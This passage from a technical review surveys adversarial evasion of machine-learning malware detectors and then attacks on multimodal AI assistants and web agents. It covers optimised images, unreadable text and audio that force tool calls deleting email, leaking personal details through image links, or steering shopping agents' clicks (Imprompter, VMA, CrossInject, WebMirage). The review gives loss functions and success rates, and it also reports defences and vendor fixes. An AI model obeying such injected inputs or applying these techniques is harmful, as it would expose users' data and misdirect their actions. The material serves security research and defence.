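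The attack could only change 0s to 1s, because removing a feature might break the app. It could add only features that an app declares in its manifest, the file that lists its components and permissions, where a new entry takes one line and doesn't change the code. In each round, the attacker computed how strongly each permitted feature would raise the "harmless" score and added the most effective one, up to a limit of 20 additions. Each addition flipped one bit, so the number of flipped bits is a good measure of the change here, though it is a poor one for pixels.

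The attack made between 35% and 84% of previously detected malware pass as harmless, depending on the network. The average number of added features ranged from about 10 to 18. The network design that Grosse and colleagues chose for their defence tests had about 98% accuracy on ordinary apps but missed about 64% of the attacked malware. The attack required full access to the network and produced a feature vector, not an app. The argument that a matching app would still work relies on the kind of feature added, and it is reasonable for manifest entries.

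Grosse and colleagues also tried to make the networks harder to fool. Reducing the number of features mostly made them easier to fool. A network trained only on manifest features, all of which the attacker could add, failed on up to 99% of the attacked malware. Retraining on adversarial examples helped most networks, but how much it helped depended on the settings.

### A commercial product in 2019

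In July 2019 the Australian firm Skylight Cyber disclosed a way to evade CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product based on a machine-learning model. According to SC Media, a trade publication, Skylight's researchers found that the model was biased towards a popular video game. After they added text from the game's program to the top ten malicious programs of May 2019, the product missed all ten. SC Media traced the bias to exceptions that the vendor had made for the game's files, perhaps to prevent false alarms.

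BlackBerry Cylance (2019) confirmed the flaw but denied that it was a universal bypass, saying that it affected one anti-malware component in certain circumstances. The vendor added controls to its feature-extraction software to detect tampering and keep it from affecting the score. It also strengthened the model to detect when certain features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate.

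Skylight's Ashkenazy, quoted in TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, thought a real fix would require making the model much less dependent on text, then retraining and thoroughly validating it. CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, expected the patch to stop the specific text from working and make similar bypasses harder to find, but foresaw no easy solution to the broader weakness. That September, BlackBerry Cylance's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019) announced that the testing firm SE Labs had tried Skylight's techniques and others on common malware, and that the updated model had caught every variant. The vendor had requested the test, and its announcement doesn't include the number of files used. The result is some evidence that the repair worked against known techniques, but little evidence that it would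 stop an attacker who studies the new model.

### Detectors in 2025 and 2026

Joyce and colleagues' dataset covers 3.2 million files in six formats, all first submitted between September 2023 and December 2024 to VirusTotal, a service that runs files through about 70 antivirus products. They trained a detector on files from the first 52 weeks and tested it on files from the last 12. It caught 94.48% of the malware while flagging 1% of harmless files. At that rate, a company that scans 50,000 harmless files a day would get 500 false alarms. They note that many uses require a false-alarm rate below 0.1%.

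They also collected 6,315 malicious files that every product on VirusTotal had missed at first. They mixed these with the harmless test files and measured precision-recall AUC, which reaches 1 if a detector ranks every malicious file above every harmless one. The detector scored 0.57, compared with 0.997 on the ordinary test set. Some of the drop occurred because only 2% of the files were malicious, instead of half. But the detector scored 0.90 on a test with an even smaller share of malware, drawn from families absent from its training data, so the missed files must be unusually hard to recognise. The malware's creators may have hidden it in many ways, not necessarily by targeting a learned model.

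EXE-Bench measures deliberate evasion more directly. Ponte and colleagues trained all 30 detectors on the same programs from 2017 or earlier. They then used several attacks to make increasingly large changes to malware from that period while preserving its behaviour. The robustness score is the detection rate averaged across these sizes of change, so a detector that caught every altered file would score 1. F1 combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and its maximum is also 1.

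| Detector | What it reads | F1 at deployment | F1 on files from 2019–2022 | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER trees | Extracted features | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| BBDnn | First 100 KB | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| BBDnn, certified by chunks | Fixed-size chunks | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| MalConv | First 2 MB | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| MalConv, certified by chunks | Fixed-size chunks | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
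| ResNet18 | The file as a grey picture | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.01 |

A detector's accuracy on ordinary files barely predicts how well it withstands attack. MalConv matched the feature-based trees at deployment but did far worse on edited files. BBDnn's good score may be partly due to its short reading window, because much of the content the attacks added fell outside it.

The certified detectors guarantee that changing a limited number of bytes will not change their verdict. Most adapt randomised smoothing or a related method that takes a vote over many noisy or partial copies of a file. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) objects that such guarantees assume small changes, whereas malware authors only need to keep the program working. The EXE-Bench results support this objection. When an attack adds a lot of material from harmless programs, many chunks look harmless and can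 outvote the rest. Voting over chunks raised the scores of two weaker networks, but to no more than 0.19. Even the comparison favoured the certified detectors, because attacking them directly took too much computing power, so Ponte and colleagues tested them only with files optimised against other models.

Certification also makes false alarms harder to control. The operator of an ordinary detector can set the false-alarm rate by changing the alarm threshold. Doing this to a certified detector might invalidate its guarantee, so the benchmark held the other models to 1% false alarms but left the certified ones at whatever rate the vote produced. Some certified detectors were also slow. The inference score of the version that votes over copies with randomly deleted bytes corresponds to about three seconds per file, compared with about 0.02 seconds for BBDnn.

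Adversarial training was too slow for the benchmark. The fastest published method that Ponte and colleagues considered took 5.7 days to make three passes through fewer than 300,000 files, while the feature-based trees trained in four minutes once the features were ready. Adversarial training also often lowers accuracy on unaltered files, although *RoMA* (2025) reports an improvement on the related task of attributing malware to its source.

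Another approach is to constrain the model so that adding a feature can never lower the malware score. An attacker then gains nothing by adding harmless-looking content. *Living off the Analyst* (2024) describes the reasoning behind such models: only malware tries to evade detection, so a detector should look for signs of malice and otherwise assume that a file is harmless. This constraint doesn't protect against an attacker who can remove or disguise those signs. The model also has to ignore evidence that a file is harmless, which probably makes false alarms harder to avoid.

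Attack success rates are hard to compare across detectors when each rate counts only the malware that the detector caught before the attack, because each detector catches a different set. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) therefore tests every detector on the malware that all of them caught before the attack, which is mostly malware that is easy to detect.

### Whether other layers make up for it

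Vendors usually combine the learned model with other checks, so fooling it might matter less in practice. One reason to expect this is that altered programs seem to transfer less well than altered images. *On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples* (Salman, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found that files made to evade one detector were generally less effective against others, and that large changes could reveal the tool that made them.

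Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026), in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, tested evasion attacks on OBELISK, a three-layer detector they built. It first compares a file with signatures, byte patterns that analysts have taken from known malware. A feature-based static model judges files that match no signature, and an emulator runs some of them so that a dynamic model can classify their behaviour. The team altered 700 malicious programs and counted an attack as successful if any method tried on a program got it past the whole system.

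In the most robust version, signatures stopped about 75% of the attacks when the attacker didn't know them, even if the attacker had a copy of the static model. They stopped about 25% when the attacker knew the signatures and avoided triggering them. On ordinary test files, the signatures correctly flagged about 13% of all files as malware, which is a little over a quarter of the malware. Much of the protection against attackers who didn't know the signatures therefore seems to have come from the attackers' own additions, which matched signatures that the original malware didn't. *Demystifying the Role of Rule-based Detection in AI Systems* (Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by the same group, reported this effect when fragments of a harmless program matched a rule that the intact program did not.

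Keeping signatures secret is difficult because many products store them on customers' machines. Signatures can also cause false alarms that adjusting the learned model will not remove. In the 2025 study, the rules alone flagged about 0.9% of harmless files. For OBELISK, the team discarded every rule that had raised a false alarm on the training data, which left 236 rules and very few false alarms.

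OBELISK's behaviour layer, a dynamic model, rarely stopped files that had passed the first two layers, even though the edits don't change what the program does and so shouldn't hide anything from it. It was less accurate than the static model to begin with. Commercial monitors that watch programs on a real machine may do better, but the attacks in this test didn't try to disguise behaviour, whereas Tarallo's do.

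When a detector has little time to spend on each file, its learned model's output determines whether the other checks run, which gives attackers another opening. Emulation took about eight seconds per file, so the faster versions of OBELISK sent a file to the behaviour layer only when the static model was uncertain. An attacker could avoid that layer by making the static model classify a file as harmless with high confidence. The most robust version emulated every file that the static model classified as harmless, and took at least four seconds per file on average.

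Moving behaviour analysis to the cloud reduces the load on the customer's machine, but Ponte and colleagues warn that malware which evades the local layers may do its damage before the cloud responds. Vendors can fix cloud systems faster, though. BlackBerry Cylance had corrected its cloud scoring by 21 July 2019, three days after Skylight's disclosure, while its software update for customers' machines was still days away.

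## Assistants driven to call tools by optimised inputs

A malware detector returns one verdict per file. The language model in an assistant chooses each token it writes from a vocabulary of tens of thousands or more, so an attacker who wants a particular tool call must make it choose particular tokens at many steps in a row.

### A tool call as a chain of classifications

Let c be the text the model has received, x the image, δ the perturbation, and y₁ to yₘ the tokens of the call the attacker wants. The probability that the model writes the whole call is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

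P(y | c, x + δ) = P(y₁ | c, x + δ) · P(y₂ | c, x + δ, y₁) · … · P(yₘ | c, x + δ, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

Each factor assumes that the earlier target tokens are already in place, so the formula is exact and doesn't require the choices to be independent. Attackers usually minimise the negative logarithm of this product, which is a sum with one term per token:

L(δ) = −Σ log P(yᵢ | c, x + δ, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

If a tool call has 20 tokens and each has a probability of 0.95, the model writes the whole call 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). At 0.99 per token the figure is 82%, and to reach 90% the attacker needs about 0.995. Longer calls are harder to produce, so a call of 100 tokens at 0.99 each succeeds only 37% of the time.

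These figures apply when the software picks each token at random according to its probability. If the software always picks the most probable token, it will choose any target token with a probability above one half, so the chain at 0.95 succeeds every time. The attacker then only has to make the target token the most probable one at every step, as NVIDIA did for the single word "go" in the traffic-light demonstration.

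To lower the loss, the attacker needs its gradient with respect to the pixels. Every operation between the pixels and the token scores has a derivative, so the attacker can backpropagate from the scores through the language model and the image encoder to the image. The attacker supplies the target tokens as if the model had already written them, so one pass scores the whole call. The attacker then changes the pixels slightly and repeats the process, much as in projected gradient descent (PGD).

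Backpropagating through the image encoder alone, without the language model, takes less computation. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) describes an attack that does this and makes a model describe a military tank as an ambulance. The method is probably better suited to making a model misjudge a scene than to making it produce the exact characters of a tool call.

### Pictures that trigger email and booking calls

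Fu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Misusing Tools in Large Language Models With Visual Adversarial Examples*, used altered pictures to make a model write tool calls. They attacked LLaMA Adapter, an open model that takes images and text, with full access to its weights. They wanted the user to notice nothing, so the model had to answer the user's question normally and then add the attacker's call, which the surrounding software would execute without displaying it. Their loss has three terms:

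−log P(call | question, answer, image) − λᵣ · log P(answer | question, image) + λᵢ · ‖δ‖

The first term rewards the exact call. The second rewards the answer the model would have given without the attack, and the third penalises visible changes to the picture. The weights λᵣ and λᵢ set how much the second and third terms count. An attacker can't know what the user will ask, so Fu and colleagues averaged the loss over 100 questions that would fit any picture and about 1,800 general ones.

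The experiment tested five tool calls on each of three pictures. One call deleted all the user's email, and another sent a fixed greeting to the attacker. The third sent spam with a link to a university mailing list. The fourth booked a ticket through a travel plug-in, which required a long block of structured text. The fifth leaked the conversation by copying the user's words into a web address. The table gives the success rates in per cent for each picture, on questions not used to train the attack. A call is valid if it has the right form and would run, and exact if every argument is also correct.

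| Call | Valid, questions about the picture | Exact, questions about the picture | Valid, other questions | Exact, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete all email | 98 / 90 / 92 | 98 / 90 / 92 | 78 / 55 / 73 | 78 / 55 / 73 |
| Send a greeting | 98 / 92 / 100 | 98 / 92 / 100 | 69 / 61 / 69 | 69 / 58 / 69 |
| Send spam with a link | 100 / 100 / 86 | 100 / 68 / 0 | 61 / 48 / 31 | 56 / 31 / 0 |
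| Book a ticket | 22 / 0 / 46 | 20 / 0 / 44 | 9 / 0 / 9 | 8 / 0 / 9 |
| Leak the conversation | 34 / 0 / 32 | 2 / 0 / 10 | 23 / 0 / 27 | 6 / 0 / 8 |

The abstract's figure of about 98% therefore applies to the easier calls on favourable pictures and questions. Success fell as the calls got longer and less like ordinary language, as expected from the token arithmetic. With one picture, the model wrote a valid spam email 86% of the time but never the exact one, and a single wrong character in the link is enough to prevent an exact match. The leak was harder because its target changed with every question, so no fixed string of tokens would work.

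For the three email calls, Fu and colleagues also tried questions from a different source, including some that GPT-4 wrote for each picture. Most results held up, but on one picture the exact rate for deleting email fell from 90% to 62%. All these numbers are the best of three attempts, because attempts that differed only in their random starting point could range from near-perfect to useless. An attacker can also keep the best attempt, so the numbers are a fair estimate of the threat, but not of how reliably the method works. Optimising a picture took eight to ten hours on a single graphics card.

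The altered pictures stayed close to the originals, with structural similarity between 0.87 and 0.94, where 1 means identical. Fu and colleagues consider pairs scoring above 0.9 hard for people to tell apart. When they dropped the limit on visible change, the booking call was valid for 98% of questions about the picture, but similarity fell to 0.51. At a similar level of distortion, the leak call was valid every time but exact only 20% of the time.

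The attack made the answers slightly worse. Three computer science students judged whether each answer was natural and reasonable, and the share that passed fell from 48% to 37% for questions about the picture and from 86% to 77% for others. The low starting figure of 48% suggests that LLaMA Adapter wasn't very good at describing pictures even without the attack. When GPT-4 was given one answer produced under attack and three produced without it, it picked out the odd one 83% of the time for questions about the picture, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. A user who sees only one answer can't make that comparison.

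The attackers tested one fairly weak model, whose weights they had, and judged success by parsing its text. They didn't test whether the pictures would work on any other model.

### Unreadable text on two commercial assistants

The following year, much of the same team attacked commercial products in *Imprompter* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2024), optimising text instead of pictures. Text is harder to optimise because the attacker has to swap whole tokens and can't take small steps along the gradient. *Imprompter* extended an existing method, greedy coordinate gradient, which uses the gradient to estimate which replacement tokens at each position would lower the loss. The method then tries a sample of these, keeps the best replacement and repeats.

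The search began with an instruction in plain language and replaced its tokens until people could no longer read it. Fu and colleagues measured how unreadable the texts were using perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts a text poorly. Ordinary prose scores below 10 on the model they used, while their optimised texts scored between about 1,900 and 57,000. A reader who already knows the purpose can still see some hints of it. The attack is partly evasion and partly prompt injection, since the attacker optimises the tokens but the model still seems to carry out something like the original instruction.

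The attack misused image display, a tool that chat assistants need for ordinary work. When a model writes a link to an image, the user's browser fetches the image and displays it. The optimised text made the model collect details from the conversation and put them into the address of an image on the attacker's server. When the browser requested the image, a single transparent pixel, it sent those details to the attacker. In Fu and colleagues' example, a job applicant finds the text on a website that offers prompts for improving cover letters. She pastes it in with her letter, gets an empty reply and moves on.

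The target call differed for every conversation, as in the attempted leak that mostly failed in 2023. Fu and colleagues trained the attack on many conversations, each with its own correct call, and gave extra weight to the opening that all the calls shared. The software doesn't recognise a call unless its opening is correct. After that opening, the model can use its ability to summarise to fill in the rest, so the attacker has to force fewer exact tokens.

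They optimised the texts on open models and then submitted them to Mistral's Le Chat and the Chinese assistant ChatGLM. They tried to extract keywords from 98 ordinary conversations in one test, and personal details from 25 conversations about job, visa and similar applications in the other. These 25 conversations came from a collection of real chats, with invented details replacing those its publishers had removed. Daily usage limits allowed only one attempt per conversation. "Correct" in the table is the share of extracted terms that were words from the conversation or personal details.

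| Assistant | Text used | Data sought | Valid calls | Correct | Personal details taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Le Chat | Optimised | Keywords | 84.7% | 70.1% | – |
| ChatGLM | Optimised | Keywords | 99.0% | 62.5% | – |
| Le Chat | Optimised | Personal details | 100% | 70.4% | 41.2% |
| Le Chat | Plain instruction | Personal details | 44.0% | 80.2% | 48.2% |
| ChatGLM | Optimised, version 1 | Personal details | 96.0% | 0% | 0% |
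| ChatGLM | Optimised, version 2 | Personal details | 92.0% | 34.7% | 63.0% |
| ChatGLM | Plain instruction | Personal details | 40.0% | 89.1% | 48.1% |

The test conversations contained 7.4 personal details on average, so the attack on Le Chat took about three from each. On Le Chat, 70.4% of the terms it extracted were correct. The abstract gives a success rate of nearly 80% for this attack, which matches the open model's figure (79.8%). These percentages somewhat understate the harm, because they count useful context, such as the purpose of a visa application, as an error.

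A plain instruction already worked on both products in 40% or more of conversations. The last two columns count only valid calls, so the overall share of details taken on Le Chat is roughly 21% for the plain instruction and 41% for the optimised text. On ChatGLM the figures are about 19% and 58%. Optimisation roughly doubled the share taken on Le Chat and tripled it on ChatGLM, and it hid the purpose of the text from the person pasting it.

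Transfer was less predictable on ChatGLM. Version 1 had extracted some personal details on the open model, but on ChatGLM it produced valid calls that contained only a word from the attack text itself. Fu and colleagues suspect that ChatGLM runs a much larger model than the open one they used for optimisation. When the attack failed on either product, the assistant usually followed the instruction to list the keywords but put them in its visible reply instead of a tool call.

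Fu and colleagues told Mistral about the attack on 9 September 2024. Mistral rated it medium severity and fixed it four days later by no longer displaying images from outside addresses. Willison (2024), in *This prompt can make an AI chatbot identify and extract personal details*, thought all chat interfaces should restrict images this way. The fix stops data from leaving by this route even if the text can still make the model write the link. The researchers first contacted ChatGLM's team on 18 September, and the team replied a month later that it had begun working on the problem, according to the security company Bitdefender. Bitdefender also reported no evidence that criminals had used the technique.

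The paper also tests an image version of the attack, but only on a purpose-built agent that uses PaliGemma-3B, a small open model. Fu and colleagues found no commercial assistant that accepted images, could open links and had a closely related open model on which to optimise the attack. On the researchers' own agent, 82% to 88% of attempts across six pictures produced a valid call that would leak keywords. The altered images scored only 0.58 to 0.79 for similarity to the originals, because this attack did not penalise visible changes.

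### Longer outputs and combined attacks since 2025

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Attention! You Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated*, tried to control every token a VLM generates. In their tests, ordinary PGD failed to force exact sentences from LLaVA, an open model. They attributed this to the long chain of dependent predictions and the way PGD abruptly resets any pixel that leaves the budget. Their method, the Vision-language model Manipulation Attack (VMA), steadies the search with running averages of past gradients. It also uses a smooth function to keep the perturbation within the budget instead of resetting pixels.

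Wang and colleagues combined five questions, ten pictures and ten target texts, which gave 500 cases for each of four open models. Their method, VMA, succeeded in about 90% of them. One target was the full name of an academic conference, which the model had to output when asked to describe the picture. GPT-4o judged whether each output met its goal, and it may have accepted outputs that a tool-call parser would reject. None of the targets was a tool call, but a call is also a string of tokens, and the newer method was much better at forcing strings, so the failures of 2023 look less like a firm limit. Wang and colleagues found, however, that longer targets remained harder and that the images transferred poorly to models with a different architecture.

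VMA needed smaller image changes when the goal was a simple mistake. Wang and colleagues showed the models 518 photographs and asked whether each contained a certain object, which it always did. Without an attack, the models wrongly said no in 0.3% to 6.7% of cases. Changes of up to four grey levels raised this to at least 98.9% on every model. If an agent acts on what it sees, a wrong "no" may do as much damage as a forged call, and the attacker only has to change a short answer from yes to no.

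The same team also suppressed the token that ends a reply. With changes of up to four grey levels, more than 70% of attempts made the models write at least 10,000 tokens, and replies took over 200 times as long on average. This attack uses up the operator's computing time without any tool call.

VMA optimises an image for a known question. *Attention Hijacking* (2026) aims for a single image that forces the same response whatever the user asks, again with full access to the model. An attacker who can't see the user's request would need such an image. Fu and colleagues had partly achieved this in 2023 by training on many questions.

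*Manipulating Multimodal Agents via Cross-Modal Prompt Injection* (Wang, Ying and colleagues, 2025) presents CrossInject, an attack that combines altered images with text. The paper describes the attacked agents as black-box. They were a recipe writer and a poet that the researchers had built on the open models Qwen2-VL and Phi-3.5-vision, and the attack didn't use those models' gradients. The researchers used an image generator to draw a scene that matched the attacker's task, then perturbed a harmless picture by up to 16 grey levels until four public image encoders represented it much like that scene. They also optimised a string of text on another open model and added it to the user's command, and they put the malicious instruction in plain words into a document or web page that the agent would read.

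The injected tasks were to edit a sentence or judge whether a text was positive or negative, which are outside the agents' roles but involve no unauthorised tool call. When the instruction was in a document, the combined attack made the agents judge sentiment in 84% to 97% of attempts, compared with 25% to 76% for the plain instruction alone. The combined attack succeeded less often at text editing, in 25% to 66% of attempts. An earlier method using only the altered image never succeeded.

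The image did help when the plain instruction was also present. Removing its perturbation lowered success on the sentiment task by 6 to 28 percentage points, and random noise of the same size worked no better than the unaltered image. Removing the optimised text lowered success by 6 to 47 points. The image therefore seems to make the model more likely to follow an instruction it reads elsewhere. This is weaker than VMA's control over the wording, but it didn't require the weights of the model under attack. However, the attacker had to alter the image, the document and the user's own command, and someone who can change the command could often ask for the harmful task directly.

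CrossInject also worked against a small commercial vehicle that ran Qwen2-VL and was instructed to obey traffic rules. The attackers told it to accelerate along a track with a stop sign in the way. The command alone worked in 4 of 10 runs. The full attack, which added an optimised patch to the sign and optimised text to the command, worked in 9 of 10. If these additions had no effect, a gap that large would still arise about 6% of the time, so the test is suggestive at best. It also doesn't show how much of the gain came from the patch.

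Attacks using altered audio have since succeeded against deployed products. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (2026) reports average success rates of 79% to 96% on 13 models that take audio as input, regardless of what the user had asked. The rates cover six kinds of misbehaviour, from refusing a request to misusing tools. The researchers then optimised audio on their own machines and played it to commercial voice agents from Mistral and Microsoft Azure. The agents ran sensitive searches and downloaded malicious files from servers the attacker controlled, sometimes through several calls in a row. Both companies also publish open audio models, which the study attacked as well, so the attackers may have had access to models closely related to those in the products, as they did for Le Chat.

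The evidence for image attacks is even narrower. Those by the two Fu teams and the two Wang teams were tested on open models, or on agents and a vehicle built around such models. Only the 2023 and 2024 experiments made a model write tool calls. Attacks on agents that read web pages and screens are closer to everyday use, because the attacker controls only part of what the model sees.

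## Web agents and altered product pictures

A seller on a shopping site can upload a photograph of a product but can't change other sellers' listings or the site's own code. A web agent shopping for a customer receives that photograph as a small part of a screenshot. If the seller alters the photograph so that the agent picks this product over a better match, the agent makes a click that it is permitted to make, but on the wrong product.

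### Two hundred tasks on VisualWebArena

Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, studied this kind of attacker on VisualWebArena, a test environment with a shop, a forum and a classified advertisements site. They chose 200 tasks that an agent could already complete and wrote an attacker's goal for each. Some goals were to mislead the agent about a fact, such as a price, colour or seller's email address. Others were to make it take an action, such as adding a product to the basket or posting a comment. A script checked the final state of the site or the agent's answer.

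In the image attacks, the attacker could alter one picture, which took up less than 5% of the screenshot, and could change each pixel value by up to 16/256 of its range. Each run started on the page with the attacker's content, so the results don't account for agents that would never reach that page.

The most successful attack targeted a captioner, a small open model that describes each picture in words for the main model. An attacker can download the captioner and compute its gradients even when the main model is closed. Wu and colleagues optimised the pixels until the captioner wrote text they had chosen, either a false description or a direct order to the agent. This worked for 92% of captions. Agents running on GPT-4V then achieved the attacker's goal in 67% of tasks, and agents running on GPT-4o did so in 31%.

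This attack starts as evasion but becomes prompt injection when the main model reads the attacker's instruction as ordinary text. When the researchers put such instructions directly into the page's text, GPT-4o reached the attacker's goal in 40% of tasks. They suspect that GPT-4o resisted better than GPT-4V because its developer had trained it to give less weight to instructions from untrusted sources.

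Without an open captioner, the attacker has to rely on transfer. CLIP is a family of open models that represents pictures and texts as lists of numbers, called embeddings, so that a picture and its description get similar lists. Wu and colleagues used four CLIP models and looked for the perturbation that maximises

Σᵢ [cos(Eᵢ(x + δ), Tᵢ(z)) − cos(Eᵢ(x + δ), Tᵢ(z⁻))]

Here Eᵢ and Tᵢ are the image and text encoders of model i, and cos measures how similar two embeddings are. The text z describes what the attacker wants the model to see, such as a white phone, and z⁻ describes what the picture shows, such as a black one. Images made this way led GPT-4V to write the attacker's description 71% of the time. This fell to 46% without z⁻, and to between 9% and 31% with only one CLIP model.

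Agents that described a picture wrongly often did not do what the attacker wanted. When GPT-4o wrote its own captions, 38% of them matched the attacker's aim, but the agent reached the attacker's goal in only 19% of tasks. When it used no captions and saw the picture only as part of the screenshot, it reached that goal in 10% of tasks.

Wu and colleagues placed four pictures on a blank background and asked the model to select the one that matched the attacker's description. The attack succeeded 13% of the time when the pictures were small and text on the page described the originals, and 55% of the time when the pictures were large and there was no such text. A real seller also writes the product description and could change it to suit the picture. *Cross-Modal Content Optimization for Steering Web Agent Preferences* (2025) describes an attack that optimises the picture and description together,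 under rules that forbid false information in the text.

### Agents that check their own work

Some agents use extra model calls to catch mistakes. In a reflection agent, an evaluator reads the record of a finished attempt and either accepts the attempt or writes advice for another. In a tree-search agent, the main model proposes several actions and a value function scores them. Wu and colleagues added each component to the GPT-4o agent with a captioner and varied which parts received the attacker's caption. The table gives the share of tasks in which the agent reached the attacker's goal.

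| Added component | Agent without it | Main model attacked, component clean | Both attacked | Only the component attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator (reflection) | 31% | 25% | 36% | 8% |
| Value function (tree search) | 31% | 26% | 38% | 8% |

The evaluator helped when it received a clean caption and hurt when it received the altered one. With the altered caption, it accepted more of the attacker's actions and rejected some correct ones, which gave the agent another chance to make a mistake. It was not an independent check, because it read the same captions as the main model. With 200 tasks, a gap of five percentage points is only ten tasks, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

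Wu and colleagues also tested defences against the captioner attack. Telling the model to ignore planted instructions and trust the screenshot over the text didn't help, and rewording the untrusted text lowered the attack's success rate only from 31% to 27.5%. Asking GPT-4o to describe each picture separately, and replacing any caption that disagreed with its description, brought the rate close to zero. However, this requires a model call for every picture, and 70% of the pages had more than ten. An attacker could also target the new descriptions with the CLIP attack, which had already altered 38% of GPT-4o's captions.

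### Why changing pages defeat a fixed picture

The captioner receives each picture separately, so the picture's position on the page doesn't matter. An attack on the main model has to work when the model sees the whole screenshot. The seller can't predict that screenshot because the site re-ranks its results and changes its advertisements, so two customers who search for the same thing may see the product in different places and beside different items.

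Moving a picture changes how the image encoder divides it into patches, so a perturbation optimised for one position may not work in another. New content around the picture also draws some of the model's attention away from it. In *Environmental Injection Attacks against GUI Agents in Realistic Dynamic Environments*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) measured the combined effect on simulated pages from six websites, including Amazon and the video site Bilibili. They tried to make four open models write a command to visit a malicious address, and counted an attempt as successful only if the output matched that command exactly.

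A standard PGD attack, which optimised the picture without the surrounding page, succeeded in 4% to 6% of cases on average, depending on the model. An earlier method that used 12 hand-made page variations reached 6% to 11%. Zhang and colleagues' method, Chameleon, reached 17% to 50% with a generous perturbation budget of 32/255. It optimises the picture on a large number of automatically generated pages and adds a loss term equal to the model's average attention outside the picture divided by its average attention inside it. In tests of each part on two models, replacing the generated pages with 100 manually collected screenshots lowered the success rate by about 16 percentage points, and removing the attention term lowered it by 5 to 7.

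Chameleon aims for the same output on every page. That is reasonable when the output is a fixed web address but not when it is a click, because many agents number the elements on a page and ask the model to pick a number. The altered product might be number 3 when the attacker prepares the picture and number 7 when the customer searches. If the picture still makes the model write "click 3", the agent clicks on a competitor's product.

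### WebMirage and executed clicks

In *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) designed an attack called WebMirage around this numbering. While preparing the attack, the attacker has the agent's code and model weights, and knows roughly how the website looks and what its users want. Afterwards, the attacker controls one fixed picture but doesn't know the customer's exact request, where the picture will appear or what label the agent will give it.

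The attacker first identifies which places on the page could hold the picture, such as the boxes in a grid of products. In each round of optimisation, the attacker puts the picture in one of these places at random, fills the others with similar pictures and rebuilds the agent's list of labels. The target output is a click on whatever label the picture now has. In symbols, the attacker minimises

E[L(I(x + δ, k, z), qₖ, yₖ)]

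where E is the average over random choices of the place k and the neighbouring pictures z. I is the resulting screenshot, qₖ the text input with its new labels, and yₖ the matching click command. The perturbation can't succeed by memorising one number, because the correct number keeps changing.

The second change narrows the set of tokens the attack tries to control. A web agent often writes several sentences of reasoning before its command, and the software discards the reasoning. Han and colleagues automatically analysed the agent's code to trace which parts of the output reach the browser, then computed the loss from those tokens alone. This cut the average target from 88 tokens to 9.5. The loss is an average over tokens, so in an 88-token target the label may account for only about one part in 88, and the optimiser works mostly on words that have no effect.

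WebMirage succeeded in 70.4% of cases when its target was the full text, and it had not converged after 1,500 passes. It succeeded in 91.9% of cases when the target was only the executed tokens, and took 441 passes on average. Even with the full text as the target, it did far better than earlier attacks, so most of its advantage probably comes from varying the pages and labels.

The tests covered 2,250 tasks. Two research agents, SeeAct and WebVoyager, did 1,710 of them on 13 public websites for shopping, accommodation, tutoring and home services, using five open models in turn. The other 540 were in VisualWebArena's shop, with CogVLM as the open model. There the agent received either a text outline of the page or a screenshot with numbered marks. On the public sites, Han and colleagues swapped in the altered picture only in their own browser, so no customers or merchants saw it.

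An attack counted as successful only if the browser clicked on the attacker's element. The researchers kept only tasks in which the agent succeeded and chose something else when there was no attack, so every successful attack changed the agent's decision. They also adapted three earlier attacks to try to cause the same click: EIA, which puts a readable instruction in the product's text; VWA-Adv, by Wu and colleagues; and Chameleon, by Zhang and colleagues.

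| Agent | EIA | VWA-Adv | Chameleon | WebMirage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct | 6.2% | 14.5% | 16.7% | 90.0% |
| WebVoyager | 5.0% | 15.6% | 17.9% | 85.4% |
| VisualWebArena, text outline | 9.6% | 8.9% | 18.4% | 96.2% |
| VisualWebArena, numbered marks | 4.8% | 9.3% | 16.6% | 95.8% |
| Average | 6.4% | 12.1% | 17.4% | 91.9% |

These figures come from page arrangements that WebMirage had used during optimisation. On new arrangements, SeeAct clicked on the attacker's element in about 91% of shopping and accommodation cases, 88% of tutoring cases and 68% of home-service cases, averaged over the five models. Rates for individual models and types of site were 2 to 8 percentage points lower than on familiar pages. Chameleon's success rate never exceeded 12.5% on new arrangements. In a stricter test with four suitable products, WebMirage's average success rate across different numbers of new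 neighbours fell to 80.0% when the position changed as much as the test allowed.

When the picture had nothing to do with the request, the agents chose it only 1.8% to 3.0% of the time. WebMirage therefore seems to sway the agent's choice between plausible options, which is enough for a dishonest seller, but it doesn't make the agent buy whatever the attacker likes. *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (2026) studies the same situation on newer open models such as Qwen3-VL. Its test shop shows five products without prices, all of which fit the request, so a customer would have trouble telling from the result that anyone had interfered.

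SeeAct clicked on the wrong item in 90.0% of runs and completed the resulting purchase, booking or choice of provider in 86.9%. Login pages, pop-ups and loading errors caused most of the difference. The agent moved away from the attacker's item without such an obstacle in only 25 of the 265 runs that failed after the click. Rewording the customer's request in 30 ways reduced the attack's average success rate only from 94.1% to 89.8%.

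### Budget, picture size and transfer

Attacks succeeded more often when larger changes to the picture were allowed. On the shopping tasks, average success across the five models was 73.2% at a limit of 8/255, 93.8% at 16/255 and 98.9% at 32/255. Doubling the limit from 8 to 16 grey levels added about 21 percentage points, and doubling it again added about 5.

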